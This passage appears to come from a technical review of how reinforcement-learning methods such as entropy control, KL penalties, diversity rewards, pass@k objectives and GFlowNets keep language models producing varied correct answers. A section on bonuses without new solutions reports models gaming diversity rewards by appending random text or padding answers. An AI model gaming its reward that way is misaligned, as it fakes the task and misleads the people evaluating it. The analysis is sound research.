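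Suppose one candidate has a 90% chance of being the target and another has a 10% chance. Under the square-root rule, the policy samples them with probabilities of 75% and 25% and needs 1.6 attempts on average to find the target. Sampling them 90% and 10% of the time would take an average of 2 attempts, as would sampling them equally often. A search that records failed attempts can try the likelier candidate first and the other second, which takes 1.1 attempts on average. The argument for randomness therefore applies to repeated independent sampling, which pass@k measures, and is weaker for a search that keeps a record.

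Eysenbach and Levine also show that maximum-entropy training finds the policy that does best against an adversary who can change the reward. The adversary sees the policy, chooses a probability distribution q over actions, and changes each action's reward from r(a) to r(a) − log q(a). Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. If the policy always takes the first, the adversary can do no better than set q to 1 for that action, which keeps the reward at 2. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73% of the time, and its worst possible average reward is 2.31. Under the original rewards, however, it would average only 1.73, compared with 2 for always taking the first action.

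Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the guarantee to changes in the environment, provided that training uses a more pessimistic version of the reward. In one simulation, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often avoided an obstacle added after training, while the ordinary policy used one route and almost always hit it. In another simulation, a robot inserted a peg into a hole. Both policies succeeded after small shifts in the hole's position, but only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded after shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither did after larger ones. Both the theory and the experiments indicate that substantial robustness requires a fairly large entropy weight.

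These theorems guarantee a level of reward under a defined set of changes, but they don't guarantee that the policy will find several different solutions. In the example where one solution has 1,000 correct wordings and the other has 10, the optimal policy spreads evenly over the correct texts, so it uses the second solution only about 1% of the time. If a developer then blocked the first solution, about 99% of the previously correct outputs would fail. The robot's many routes were useful because some still worked when the obstacle appeared, whereas varied phrasing in a maths answer doesn't help if the solution itself is blocked.

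### Does preserving entropy improve performance?

Cui and colleagues found a close relationship between entropy and accuracy during ordinary training. They trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the total, entropy had already fallen by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relationship fitted the formula

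R = b − a exp(H),

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. When H reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a, so a run that has used up its entropy has little left to gain.

On this curve, higher entropy goes with lower performance, so the formula is not in itself a reason to keep entropy high, though it is sometimes taken as one. Preserving entropy can help only if it moves training to a curve with higher accuracy at each level of entropy. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the reinforcement-learning library verl, reports that this happened with Clip-Cov and a related method, KL-Cov. The average gains over GRPO were 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

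In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that preventing an early loss of entropy improved accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths and programming. With one update per batch, entropy declined gradually and accuracy rose steadily, whereas with two or four, entropy collapsed quickly and accuracy ended lower. The lower accuracy could also have come from the extra updates using samples from an outdated policy. But when He and colleagues kept four updates per batch and added a control that maintained entropy, accuracy improved.

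Their control adjusts the weight of the entropy bonus during training. It raises the weight by 0.005 whenever entropy is below a target of 0.2, lowers it when entropy is above, and applies the bonus only when entropy is at or below the target. Fixed weights had been hard to set. In one series of runs, a weight of 0.0001 let entropy fall towards zero, while weights of 0.0005 and above eventually made it rise sharply until the model broke down. At a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one maths dataset but rose steadily on another.

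When training samples were generated at a temperature of 0.6, entropy was close to zero from the start or within about 100 updates, and learning stalled. At 1.0, the model learned faster and had more room to improve. Larger batches and groups made no significant difference to entropy. All of these experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the models with higher entropy solved problems in more ways.

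Jin and colleagues provide further evidence that accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy. When they used the same adaptive control to keep entropy near its value before training, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook an ordinary GRPO run whose entropy collapsed. But entropy was a poor guide to performance across benchmarks. The Spearman correlation between entropy and average accuracy, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.89 on programming problems and 0.63 on instruction following. The models trained only on maths, and entropy usually falls during training, so both correlations may partly reflect how long the model had trained.

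Entropy did somewhat better as a guide to coverage:

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| Instructions (IF-Eval) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Jin and colleagues found that higher entropy was associated with higher pass@64 on all five maths benchmarks, though only weakly on AIME. They did not find this relationship in programming or instruction following. Lower entropy was also associated with less diverse responses, but a more diverse set of responses need not contain more distinct correct solutions.

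*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that their ranking by performance did not match their ranking by entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of MATH500 problems when it always took the most likely token. The method with the highest such score, 77.2%, had a pass@64 (the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts) of 92.6%, while two other methods reached 94.8% and 94.0%.

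In the same comparison, Clip-Cov gave the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between updates 3,600 and 4,000. The larger model's outputs ran to the length limit and almost never contained a final answer in the required format. Entropy control can help some training runs, but the level of entropy is not a reliable target on its own.

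### What a KL penalty can preserve

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the base model's relative probabilities among them, whatever the penalty's weight, beta. Raising beta can therefore stop training from losing variety, but it can't create variety that the base model lacks. It also keeps accuracy closer to the base model's.

ModeBench shows how much the result depends on the task. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters using six values of beta from 0.001 to 0.3. For comparison, they also trained it with no KL penalty but with replay of one stored example of each solution found. The results for two tasks at the highest beta were:

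| Task and method | Pairwise correct-mode diversity | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, beta = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, beta = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the penalty did better than replay on both measures. The base model's diversity was already 0.91, so there was plenty of variety to preserve. However, random answers are unusually likely to be correct on this task. The model must choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits, and it answers with six binary digits, one per ingredient. About 18 of the 64 possible answers are valid for the average problem, so flipping a coin for each digit would be right about 28% of the time.

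Since the number of valid answers ranges from 8 to 40, eight such guesses would have a pass@8 between 0.77 and 0.93, and the valid guesses would have a diversity between 0.91 and 0.95. The penalised model's scores fall within both ranges, so it may have kept little more than the base model's guessing, which happens to work well here. Ordinary training did worse, with a pass@8 of 0.531 in a two-run baseline, because a policy that repeats one answer gains little from eight attempts.

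On MathIR, the model solves an equation by choosing a sequence of one to four operations from a menu of six. The benchmark lists only five of the 1,554 possible sequences as correct for each problem, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. A policy that stays close to an inaccurate base model will therefore make many different mistakes.

At beta = 0.3, the optimal policy under the penalty has only about 28 times the base model's odds of being correct. If the base model were right 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy would be right 2.7% of the time and have a pass@8 of 0.20. This is close to the measured 0.207, though real problems vary in difficulty and training may not have reached the optimum. The low diversity on MathIR could mean that the base model's few correct answers were already alike, or that training still made them less varied.

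Using a KL penalty to reach the same diversity as replay reduced accuracy on average across the three tasks where the base model's diversity could be measured. But the penalty did better than replay on Python and PantryPlan, where the base model was already diverse. On graph colouring, replay gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the six penalties.

The same beta can have different effects in different training setups. He and colleagues found that in a later stage of training, a beta of just 0.001 pulled their model almost all the way back to the reference model, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving much. They dropped the penalty from their final recipe.

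### Adding variety at sampling time

Raising the temperature after training barely increased diversity in the small models that had collapsed on ModeBench. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled models trained with Dr. GRPO at six temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. The highest diversity at any temperature was 0.021 on graph colouring and 0.004 on PantryPlan. Models trained with replay reached 0.562 and 0.330 on these tasks at a temperature of 1. If training has made an alternative solution extremely unlikely, the model will still rarely produce it after a moderate increase in temperature.

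Large commercial models gave mixed results. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 480 prompts with its explicit reasoning switched off. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the average number of distinct correct solutions in eight samples from 0.67 to 1.15. About 0.14 of this gain came from solving more problems and about 0.34 from finding additional solutions to solved problems. The share of individual answers that were correct fell from 62.1% to 55.9%, which is acceptable if a program can discard the wrong ones.

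d'Aliberti and colleagues also compared temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5 on two other models. At the higher temperature, Grok 4.3 rose from 1.61 to 1.66 distinct solutions, which could be chance. Kimi K3 fell from 1.93 to 0.98, and its accuracy dropped from 96.6% to 21.3%. Nearly three quarters of its answers hit the length limit at 1.5, compared with none at 1.0. The best temperature therefore has to be found separately for each model.

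Sampling from two models can add variety without making either one more random. If two models each repeat a single solution but prefer different ones, taking four samples from each gives two solutions, while taking eight from either gives only one. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven commercial models on 1,920 prompts. Every mixed set of eight answers contained more distinct solutions than the average of the two models' own sets, by between 0.12 and 0.27.

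The advantage was smaller against the better model in each pair. The paper's main text says that a mixture covers more solutions than either model alone, but its detailed results show this for only 10 of the 21 pairs. In the other 11, taking all eight samples from the more varied model would have given at least as many distinct solutions. Mixing is still sensible when nobody has measured the models' diversity on the task, because choosing one model at random would give fewer distinct solutions on average.

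## Can the reward be changed so that different answers pay?

Suppose eight sampled answers to one prompt are all correct, but seven use solution A and one uses solution B. Ordinary training gives each a reward of 1, so GRPO makes no update and the next group will probably look similar. More randomness might produce B more often, but it affects correct and wrong answers alike. A trainer can instead reward B more than another copy of A.

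### Higher rewards for improbable answers

Under a KL penalty with equal rewards, the target distribution keeps the base model's odds between two correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues cancel those odds with a method called mode anchored reward augmentation. In each batch, the trainer picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the base model π₀ finds most probable. Every answer y whose reward reaches a chosen threshold then receives

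R(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)],

while answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

Suppose two correct answers have base probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. With equal rewards, the target makes the more common answer 100 times as likely as the rarer one. At β = 0.01, the method gives the rarer answer a bonus of 0.01 × log(0.1/0.001), or about 0.046, which makes the two equally likely under the target. This small bonus is enough because a weak penalty makes the target very sensitive to differences in reward.

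Despite its name, the method equalises individual texts rather than modes, so it favours solutions that can be worded in many ways, as an entropy bonus does. Unlike an entropy bonus, it applies only to answers above the threshold.

GX-Chen and colleagues had seen ordinary training collapse to one answer when the task was to write either 1 or 2, where wording hardly matters. With the correction, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and still learned the required format.

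The evidence for improved diversity is weaker on realistic tasks, although their project page says that the method improves diversity with no loss in quality. They trained a small chat model with a learned reward model and counted the distinct kinds of answer it gave to each prompt. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO, so there was hardly any collapse to prevent. The corrected reward gave 4.14 with the usual KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity measured by embedding distance did not improve over GRPO. Quality held up, since a second reward model not used in training scored the corrected models' answers higher.

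With the same correction, a model that designs drug molecules found 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method for this task. However, it did not find more kinds of molecules. The number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59 in one comparison and changed by at most one in the other three.

Sinha and colleagues correct for the current policy's bias towards some answers, rather than the base model's. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. In the group of seven A and one B, each A gets 1/(7/8) = 1.14 and B gets 1/(1/8) = 8. The average is 2, so the update makes A less likely and B more likely. The rewards for each solution add up to 8, however many times it appears in the group.

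If the trainer knew the exact probabilities, the policy would settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so solutions with equal rewards would end up equally likely. When the trainer estimates the probabilities from a sampled group, the correction is incomplete for rare solutions. If B has a probability of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain it, so on average it receives far less reward than A. B's probability still rises relative to A's over time, but a solution that the policy almost never samples will go unrewarded for a very long time.

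The method also needs a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same. If eight differently worded proofs counted as eight outcomes, every reward would be multiplied by 8 and nothing would change. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where this problem doesn't arise. Each task has several hypotheses that fit the evidence, such as different causal graphs consistent with the same experiments, and the full list is known. The table gives the share of valid hypotheses that each trained model found with the same number of samples.

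| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, averaged over five runs, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, the 43.9% in the table is the best of 15 settings. Groups of four gave only 17.6%, and groups of eight gave 27.5%, or 42.0% when the trainer capped the scaled reward at 5. With the same cap, groups of 32 gave 25.6% and groups of 64 gave 42.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the clear trade-off between accuracy and stability that the paper describes.

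Sinha and colleagues also report a large gain on a molecule task, where REINVENT found one molecule above the threshold in 5,000 evaluations and their method found 1,478. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it found its first hundred in only about 1,430 evaluations. The baselines must have been set up differently, so the large gain is weak evidence about the method. On the other molecule task, where the baseline worked, the gain at the lower threshold was 29%.

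### Bonuses for novelty

Novelty bonuses reward an answer for differing from earlier answers or from others in the same batch. The classic version counts how often each option has come up. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the standard rule, called the upper confidence bound, which chooses the option a with the highest value of

average reward of a + √(2 log t / n(a)),

where t is the number of choices made so far and n(a) is the number of times the rule chose a. Suppose that after 100 choices, A has averaged 0.9 over 90 attempts and B has averaged 0.6 over 10. Their scores are 1.22 and 1.56, so the rule tries B again. The bonus shrinks as B's count grows, and if A really is better, the rule will choose it more and more often. Count bonuses therefore make a search try every option before it settles, but they don't make it keep using several.

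*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts final answers rather than whole texts, because nearly every long text a language model writes is new and counting them would be useless. It adds to the reward a bonus proportional to min(1, √(1/N)), where N is the number of times the policy has given that answer to that question. A new answer gets the full bonus, and one that has appeared 100 times gets a tenth of it. In a maths problem with one correct answer, the bonus discourages the policy from repeating a popular mistake but doesn't encourage it to find a second method of reaching the correct answer.

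Other methods reward distance between embeddings. The simplest measure, average distance within a batch, can lead to a few tight clusters instead of an even spread. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit. With a quality reward alone, the model kept recommending the same city. When they added average distance to the reward, it mostly alternated between two.

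Their own method represents each of k answers as a vector of length 1, puts the dot products of all pairs into a matrix L, and adds α log det(L) to the total reward, where α sets the weight of diversity. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two vectors whose dot product is c, it equals 1 − c², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for vectors at right angles. If a third answer copies one of the first two, the determinant is 0, however far apart those two are. Because log 0 is minus infinity, the training procedure adds 1 to each diagonal entry of L. Of the three versions, this one recommended the widest range of cities.

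In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues reward each answer with its quality multiplied by its diversity. A trained classifier decides whether two answers are equivalent, and an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two have a diversity of 1. In the group of seven A and one B, each A has a diversity of 1/7 and B has a diversity of 1. B therefore gets seven times the reward of each A, the same ratio as under inverse probability scaling.

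Multiplying quality by diversity, rather than adding a diversity bonus, matters most on hard problems. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards differ only by the added bonus, so the update trains the policy purely to be unusual. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) identifies this risk, noting that diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on such problems, and favours exploring early in training rather than later. With multiplication, wrong answers with a quality of zero get no reward, however original they are.

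Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on 10,000 user prompts. They measured quality by how often another model preferred the chat model's answers to a reference, and diversity by the number of distinct answers it gave on *NoveltyBench*.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Higher reward for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 3.53 |
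| Quality × diversity | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The product was better than GRPO on both measures. It also outperformed a method from *Rewarding the Unlikely* that gives higher rewards to low-probability answers. On competition maths, Li and colleagues report higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO. The diversity figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as the one *NoveltyBench* uses for scoring. The win rates don't have this problem, since a separate model judged them.

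### Bonuses without new solutions

A policy can often earn a diversity bonus more easily by changing an answer's surface than by finding another solution. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues saw this in maths when they rewarded only the correctness of the final answer. The model gave the correct answer and then added random text, which moved the embeddings apart. It still did this after they tried to make the bonus depend on relevance. They switched to a reward model that scored the quality of the whole response.

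An example that Li and colleagues present as a success shows a milder version of this. A user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and said that no reasoning was needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, each with several lines of justification despite the user's request. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their justifications differ, but someone looking for shops would count only three suggestions.

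Designers can counter each known exploit separately. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists irrelevant, malformed, wordy and superficially different responses as ways to exploit a reward for diversity alone. Its own reward measures each answer's distance to the nearest other answer, so copies earn little, and gives the bonus only to answers above a prompt-dependent quality threshold. The method also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors, and removes any hidden reasoning before computing the embeddings.

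*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* addresses another shortcut, in which a policy could collect the count bonus by writing a new number at the end of the same reasoning. To discourage this, the update adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, not those of the final answer. A policy might still find other shortcuts despite these measures, so the final count of modes should use a rule that the policy was not trained on.

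Rewarding rare answers also magnifies the checker's mistakes. Suppose a group of eight contains six correct copies of A and two different wrong answers that the checker accepts by mistake. With ordinary rewards, the wrong answers receive a quarter of the group's total. Inverse probability scaling gives each A a reward of 1.33 and each wrong answer a reward of 8, so the wrong answers receive two thirds of the total. Multiplying quality by diversity gives them 54%.

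The correction based on the base model can amplify the checker's errors further. If the checker accepts a wrong answer with a base probability of one in a million, the usual target keeps it 100,000 times less likely than a correct answer with a base probability of 0.1. The corrected target makes the two equally likely. These methods are therefore safest where the checker is very reliable. A learned reward model is also likely to score unusual answers least accurately.

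### Rewarding a set of attempts

Another approach is to train on pass@k directly, so that a set of k answers earns 1 if any of them is correct. This seems like a reward for variety because extra correct answers add nothing. For a single prompt, though, it gives no reason to prefer one correct answer to another. If p is the policy's probability of being correct, differentiating the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives

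∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

Since p is pass@1, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a positive number. The two gradients point in the same direction, so pass@k training treats A and B as ordinary training does.

The change is in the weight that training gives to different prompts. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that GRPO also reweights prompts. With large groups and no clipping, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin(√p), where p is the probability of answering a prompt correctly. This multiplies each prompt's pass@1 gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)).

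| Chance of success, p | Weight for pass@1 | Weight under GRPO | Weight for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.0000008 |

GRPO keeps training heavily on problems that the policy already solves 90% of the time, whereas pass@8 training barely updates the policy on them, which can indirectly preserve variety. In the earlier example with two correct answers and one wrong one, accuracy started at 80%. Exact pass@8 training would follow the same path towards a single answer, but about 10,000 times more slowly at first. It would keep both correct answers mainly because it would hardly train on that prompt.

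Training on distinct@k, the expected number of distinct correct modes, does reward different correct answers. The weight on increasing a mode's probability, pₘ, is k(1 − pₘ)^(k−1), which is the pass@k weight with the probability of one mode in place of the total probability of a correct answer. For the earlier policy, which is right 90% of the time and splits its correct answers 95/5 between two modes, the weights at k = 8 are about 0.00001 for the common mode and 5.8 for the rare one. Under pass@8, both have a weight of 0.0000008. The drawback is that the trainer again needs a rule for recognising modes, which pass@k doesn't require.

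### When pass@k rewards hedging

Pass@k does favour variety when the policy cannot tell which answer is correct. Suppose A is right for 60% of the prompts that look a certain way and B is right for the other 40%. If the policy chooses A with probability q, then

pass@2 = 1 − 0.6(1 − q)² − 0.4q².

Always answering A gives 0.60, while the maximum is 0.76, at q = 0.6. Mixing answers now raises the reward because a second A is useless whenever A is wrong, while B might succeed. With eight attempts, the best policy chooses A about 51% of the time and has a pass@8 of 0.996.

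This gain lowers accuracy on single attempts. The best policy for two attempts is right only 52% of the time on each, while always answering A is right 60% of the time. A system that remembers its first answer doesn't need randomness, because it can try A and then B.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a general method on this idea. It replaces the single reward function with a distribution over possible reward functions and scores sets of answers with a formula other than a simple average. In the earlier example of formal and comic poems, offering some comic ones becomes worthwhile if each user sees two poems and keeps the better one. According to the paper, the method produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward. That can be true when the options are equally good on average, but with a 60/40 split, mixing the two kinds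 must lower the average score of a single poem.

Pass@k still doesn't reward a policy for keeping several solutions that are all known to work, so a policy trained this way may produce several different guesses when the answer is uncertain but only one solution when it can solve the problem reliably.

### Graded rewards and risk

For graded scores, the equivalent of pass@k is max@k, the expected best score among k attempts. Suppose a steady policy always scores 6 and a risky one scores 0 or 10 with equal probability. The steady policy has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the best of two attempts averages 7.5 for the risky policy and only 6 for the steady one. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same averages to show how ordinary training can favour the wrong policy for someone who keeps only the best result.

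Under max@k, an answer's credit is the average amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 other attempts. For the risky policy with k = 2, a score of 10 earns a credit of 5 and a score of 0 earns nothing. Max@k therefore rewards variation in scores rather than in solutions, so a policy that produces two different solutions that both always score 6 does no better than a policy that produces only one of them.

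Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, illustrate how rewarding the best of k samples favours risk, using a policy that picks a number near an adjustable centre. The reward is the square of the number up to 1 and zero beyond that. As k increases, the best centre moves closer to 1, because more samples can overshoot and score zero as long as one lands just below 1.

The simplest way to train for these objectives is to give every answer in a set the set's score. The gradient is correct on average but noisy, because wrong answers are reinforced whenever a correct one is in the same set. Zhang and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, the simple method got worse as the set size k rose from 2 to 8. Their alternative draws 16 answers and calculates each one's credit from all possible sets of k. It did best when the k used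 in training matched the number of attempts allowed in testing.

Walder and Karkhanis also average over possible sets, and their results show how much the method reduces accuracy on a single attempt. They trained two models on maths, programming and ARC-AGI-1 (a benchmark of visual puzzles), with 16 samples per prompt and three runs per setting.

| Model and task | pass@1, trained for k = 1 | pass@1, trained for k = 8 | pass@16, trained for k = 1 | pass@16, trained for k = 8 |
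|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, maths | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

In maths and programming, training for eight attempts (k = 8) raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by about 2 to 4. An entropy bonus did less well, even though Walder and Karkhanis reported only its best setting. Training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1 avoided the loss in pass@1.

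Small differences in these results are unreliable. After ordinary training, Llama's programming score rose by only 0.07 points from one attempt to two, then by 1.77 from two to four. For a fixed policy, each extra attempt adds no more than the one before, so noise must account for some of this pattern. The comparisons also leave out the models before training, so they show that pass@k training beats ordinary training at 16 attempts, but not whether it avoids the loss of coverage Yue and colleagues found relative to the base model.

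*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise in Walder and Karkhanis's method, which gives each answer a credit that is never negative. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline so that the credits in every group add up to zero. With k = 2 in training, their method improved average pass@256 on five maths benchmarks by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the test allowed only a few attempts.

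### Problems with no successes

On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, ordinary training stalled and pass@k training did far better, even on a single attempt. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. Pass@k training did not make more of these problems solvable, and larger values of k gave worse results than ordinary training.

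Pass@k training multiplies the contribution of each success by k(1 − p)^(k−1), so it cannot help when no sampled answer is correct. As p approaches zero, this weight approaches k, so each rare success counts up to k times as much. Ordinary training on ARC-AGI-1 solved some puzzles, so its policy must occasionally have sampled correct answers for pass@k training to amplify.

Qu and colleagues also criticise pass@k for giving some of the reward to wrong answers, which they say narrows the gap between right and wrong. Whether the gap narrows depends on how it is measured. When one of eight samples is correct, the basic estimator that Walder and Karkhanis derive gives the correct answer a weight of 0.50 and each wrong one 0.21 for k = 4, compared with 0.125 and 0 for k = 1. The gap is larger at k = 4 in absolute terms but smaller relative to the correct answer's weight, so the effect on learning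 depends on how the trainer normalises the rewards.

A reward can give more weight to a rare success only after the policy has produced one. Qu and colleagues made more progress by changing the prompts. During training, they mixed the original problems with versions that included the opening of a human-written solution. Where possible, each opening was just long enough for the model to succeed at least once. The model learned to solve more of the problems even without the opening.

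## Can a policy learn to sample good answers in proportion to their quality?

If two solutions have a reward of 1 and a third has a reward of 0.5, a policy that samples in proportion to reward produces them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.90 instead of the maximum of 1, but it keeps producing all three. Bonuses and corrections to individual rewards can push a policy towards such a mixture. Distribution-matching methods specify the target mixture first, then train the policy to reproduce it.

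### Flow in equals flow out

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method of this kind, the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, such as by adding one fragment at a time to a molecule, and receives a reward only for the finished object.

The possible steps form something like a network of pipes. Water enters at the empty object, runs through partly built ones, and leaves at each finished object x at a rate equal to its reward R(x). At every partly built object, the flow in must equal the flow out. The policy takes each step with a probability equal to that step's share of the flow leaving the current object. Bengio and colleagues prove that this policy produces each finished object x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the total reward of all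 finished objects.

Suppose each object is made of two blocks, each of type A or B, and their order doesn't matter. AA has a reward of 1, AB has 2 and BB has 3, so the total reward, Z, is 6. AB can be built starting from either block, and in this example half of its flow arrives by each route.

| Step | Flow | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Start → A | 2 | 1/3 |
| Start → B | 4 | 2/3 |
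| A → AA | 1 | 1/2 |
| A → AB | 1 | 1/2 |
| B → AB | 1 | 1/4 |
| B → BB | 3 | 3/4 |

The policy produces AA with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, AB with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and BB with probability 1/2, in proportion to their rewards.

A simpler method would value each first step by the total reward of everything it can lead to, which is 3 for A and 5 for B. This counts AB twice, so the policy would produce AB half the time and BB only 3/8 of the time, although BB has the higher reward. In general, this method samples objects in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. A large molecule can be assembled in far more orders than a small one, so the policy would rarely produce small molecules.

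In real problems, a neural network estimates the flows, and training penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the flow into and out of each state. A later loss, trajectory balance, checks a whole route at once. It requires

Z × (probabilities of the steps forward) = R(x) × (probabilities of the steps back).

The probabilities of the steps back, called the backward policy, describe how an object's flow divides among its routes. For the route through A to AB, the left side is 6 × 1/3 × 1/2 and the right side is 2 × 1/2, so both equal 1.

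### The molecule experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested GFlowNets on a space of up to 10^16 partly or fully built molecules. The reward was a neural network's prediction of how strongly a molecule binds to one protein, scaled so that most scores fell between 0 and 10. They compared the GFlowNet with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with MARS, a Markov chain method that repeatedly edits a molecule and randomly accepts or rejects each edit, with a bias towards high rewards. Each method could train on up to a million molecules.

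Among each method's best 1,000 molecules, the average similarity between pairs was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO, on a scale where 1 means identical structural features. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 different core structures with a score above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100.

In a second experiment, each method proposed 200 molecules per round. A slower docking simulation scored them, and the predictor was retrained on the results. The GFlowNet found better molecules than MARS or random selection did, while PPO's training failed. Variety is useful here because the predictor is sometimes wrong, and the same error would affect all 200 molecules if they were similar.

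### What proportional sampling costs

Proportional sampling can produce mostly poor outputs when they greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose a task has two solutions with a reward of 1 and 1,000 poor outputs with a reward of 0.01. The poor outputs have a total reward of 10 and the solutions have a total of 2, so a perfect proportional sampler would draw 83% of its samples from the poor outputs. Squaring every reward reduces the poor outputs' total to 0.1 and their share of samples to about 5%.

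Researchers who use GFlowNets therefore often raise the reward to a power. This works well in this example because the two solutions have equal rewards and all the other outputs have much lower ones. Suppose instead that the solutions have rewards of 1 and 0.9, and that the 1,000 other outputs each have a reward of 0.5.

| Power | Share of samples on the 1,000 mediocre outputs | Odds of the best solution against the second |
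|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 97% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 42% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 14 | 5% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 194 to 1 |

With a million mediocre outputs, reducing their share to 5% would mean raising the reward to a power of about 24, and the best solution would then be 12.5 times as likely as the second best. As the power grows, the target approaches a policy that always produces the single best output, which is the policy that maximises expected reward.

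Sharpening also magnifies errors in the reward. Later experiments on the same molecule task used powers of up to 16. With a power of 16, a molecule with a predicted score of 8.8 is 4.6 times as likely as one with a predicted score of 8. The 0.8-point difference is about the size of the predictor's typical error in testing, so the two molecules might be equally good.

### Equivalence with entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

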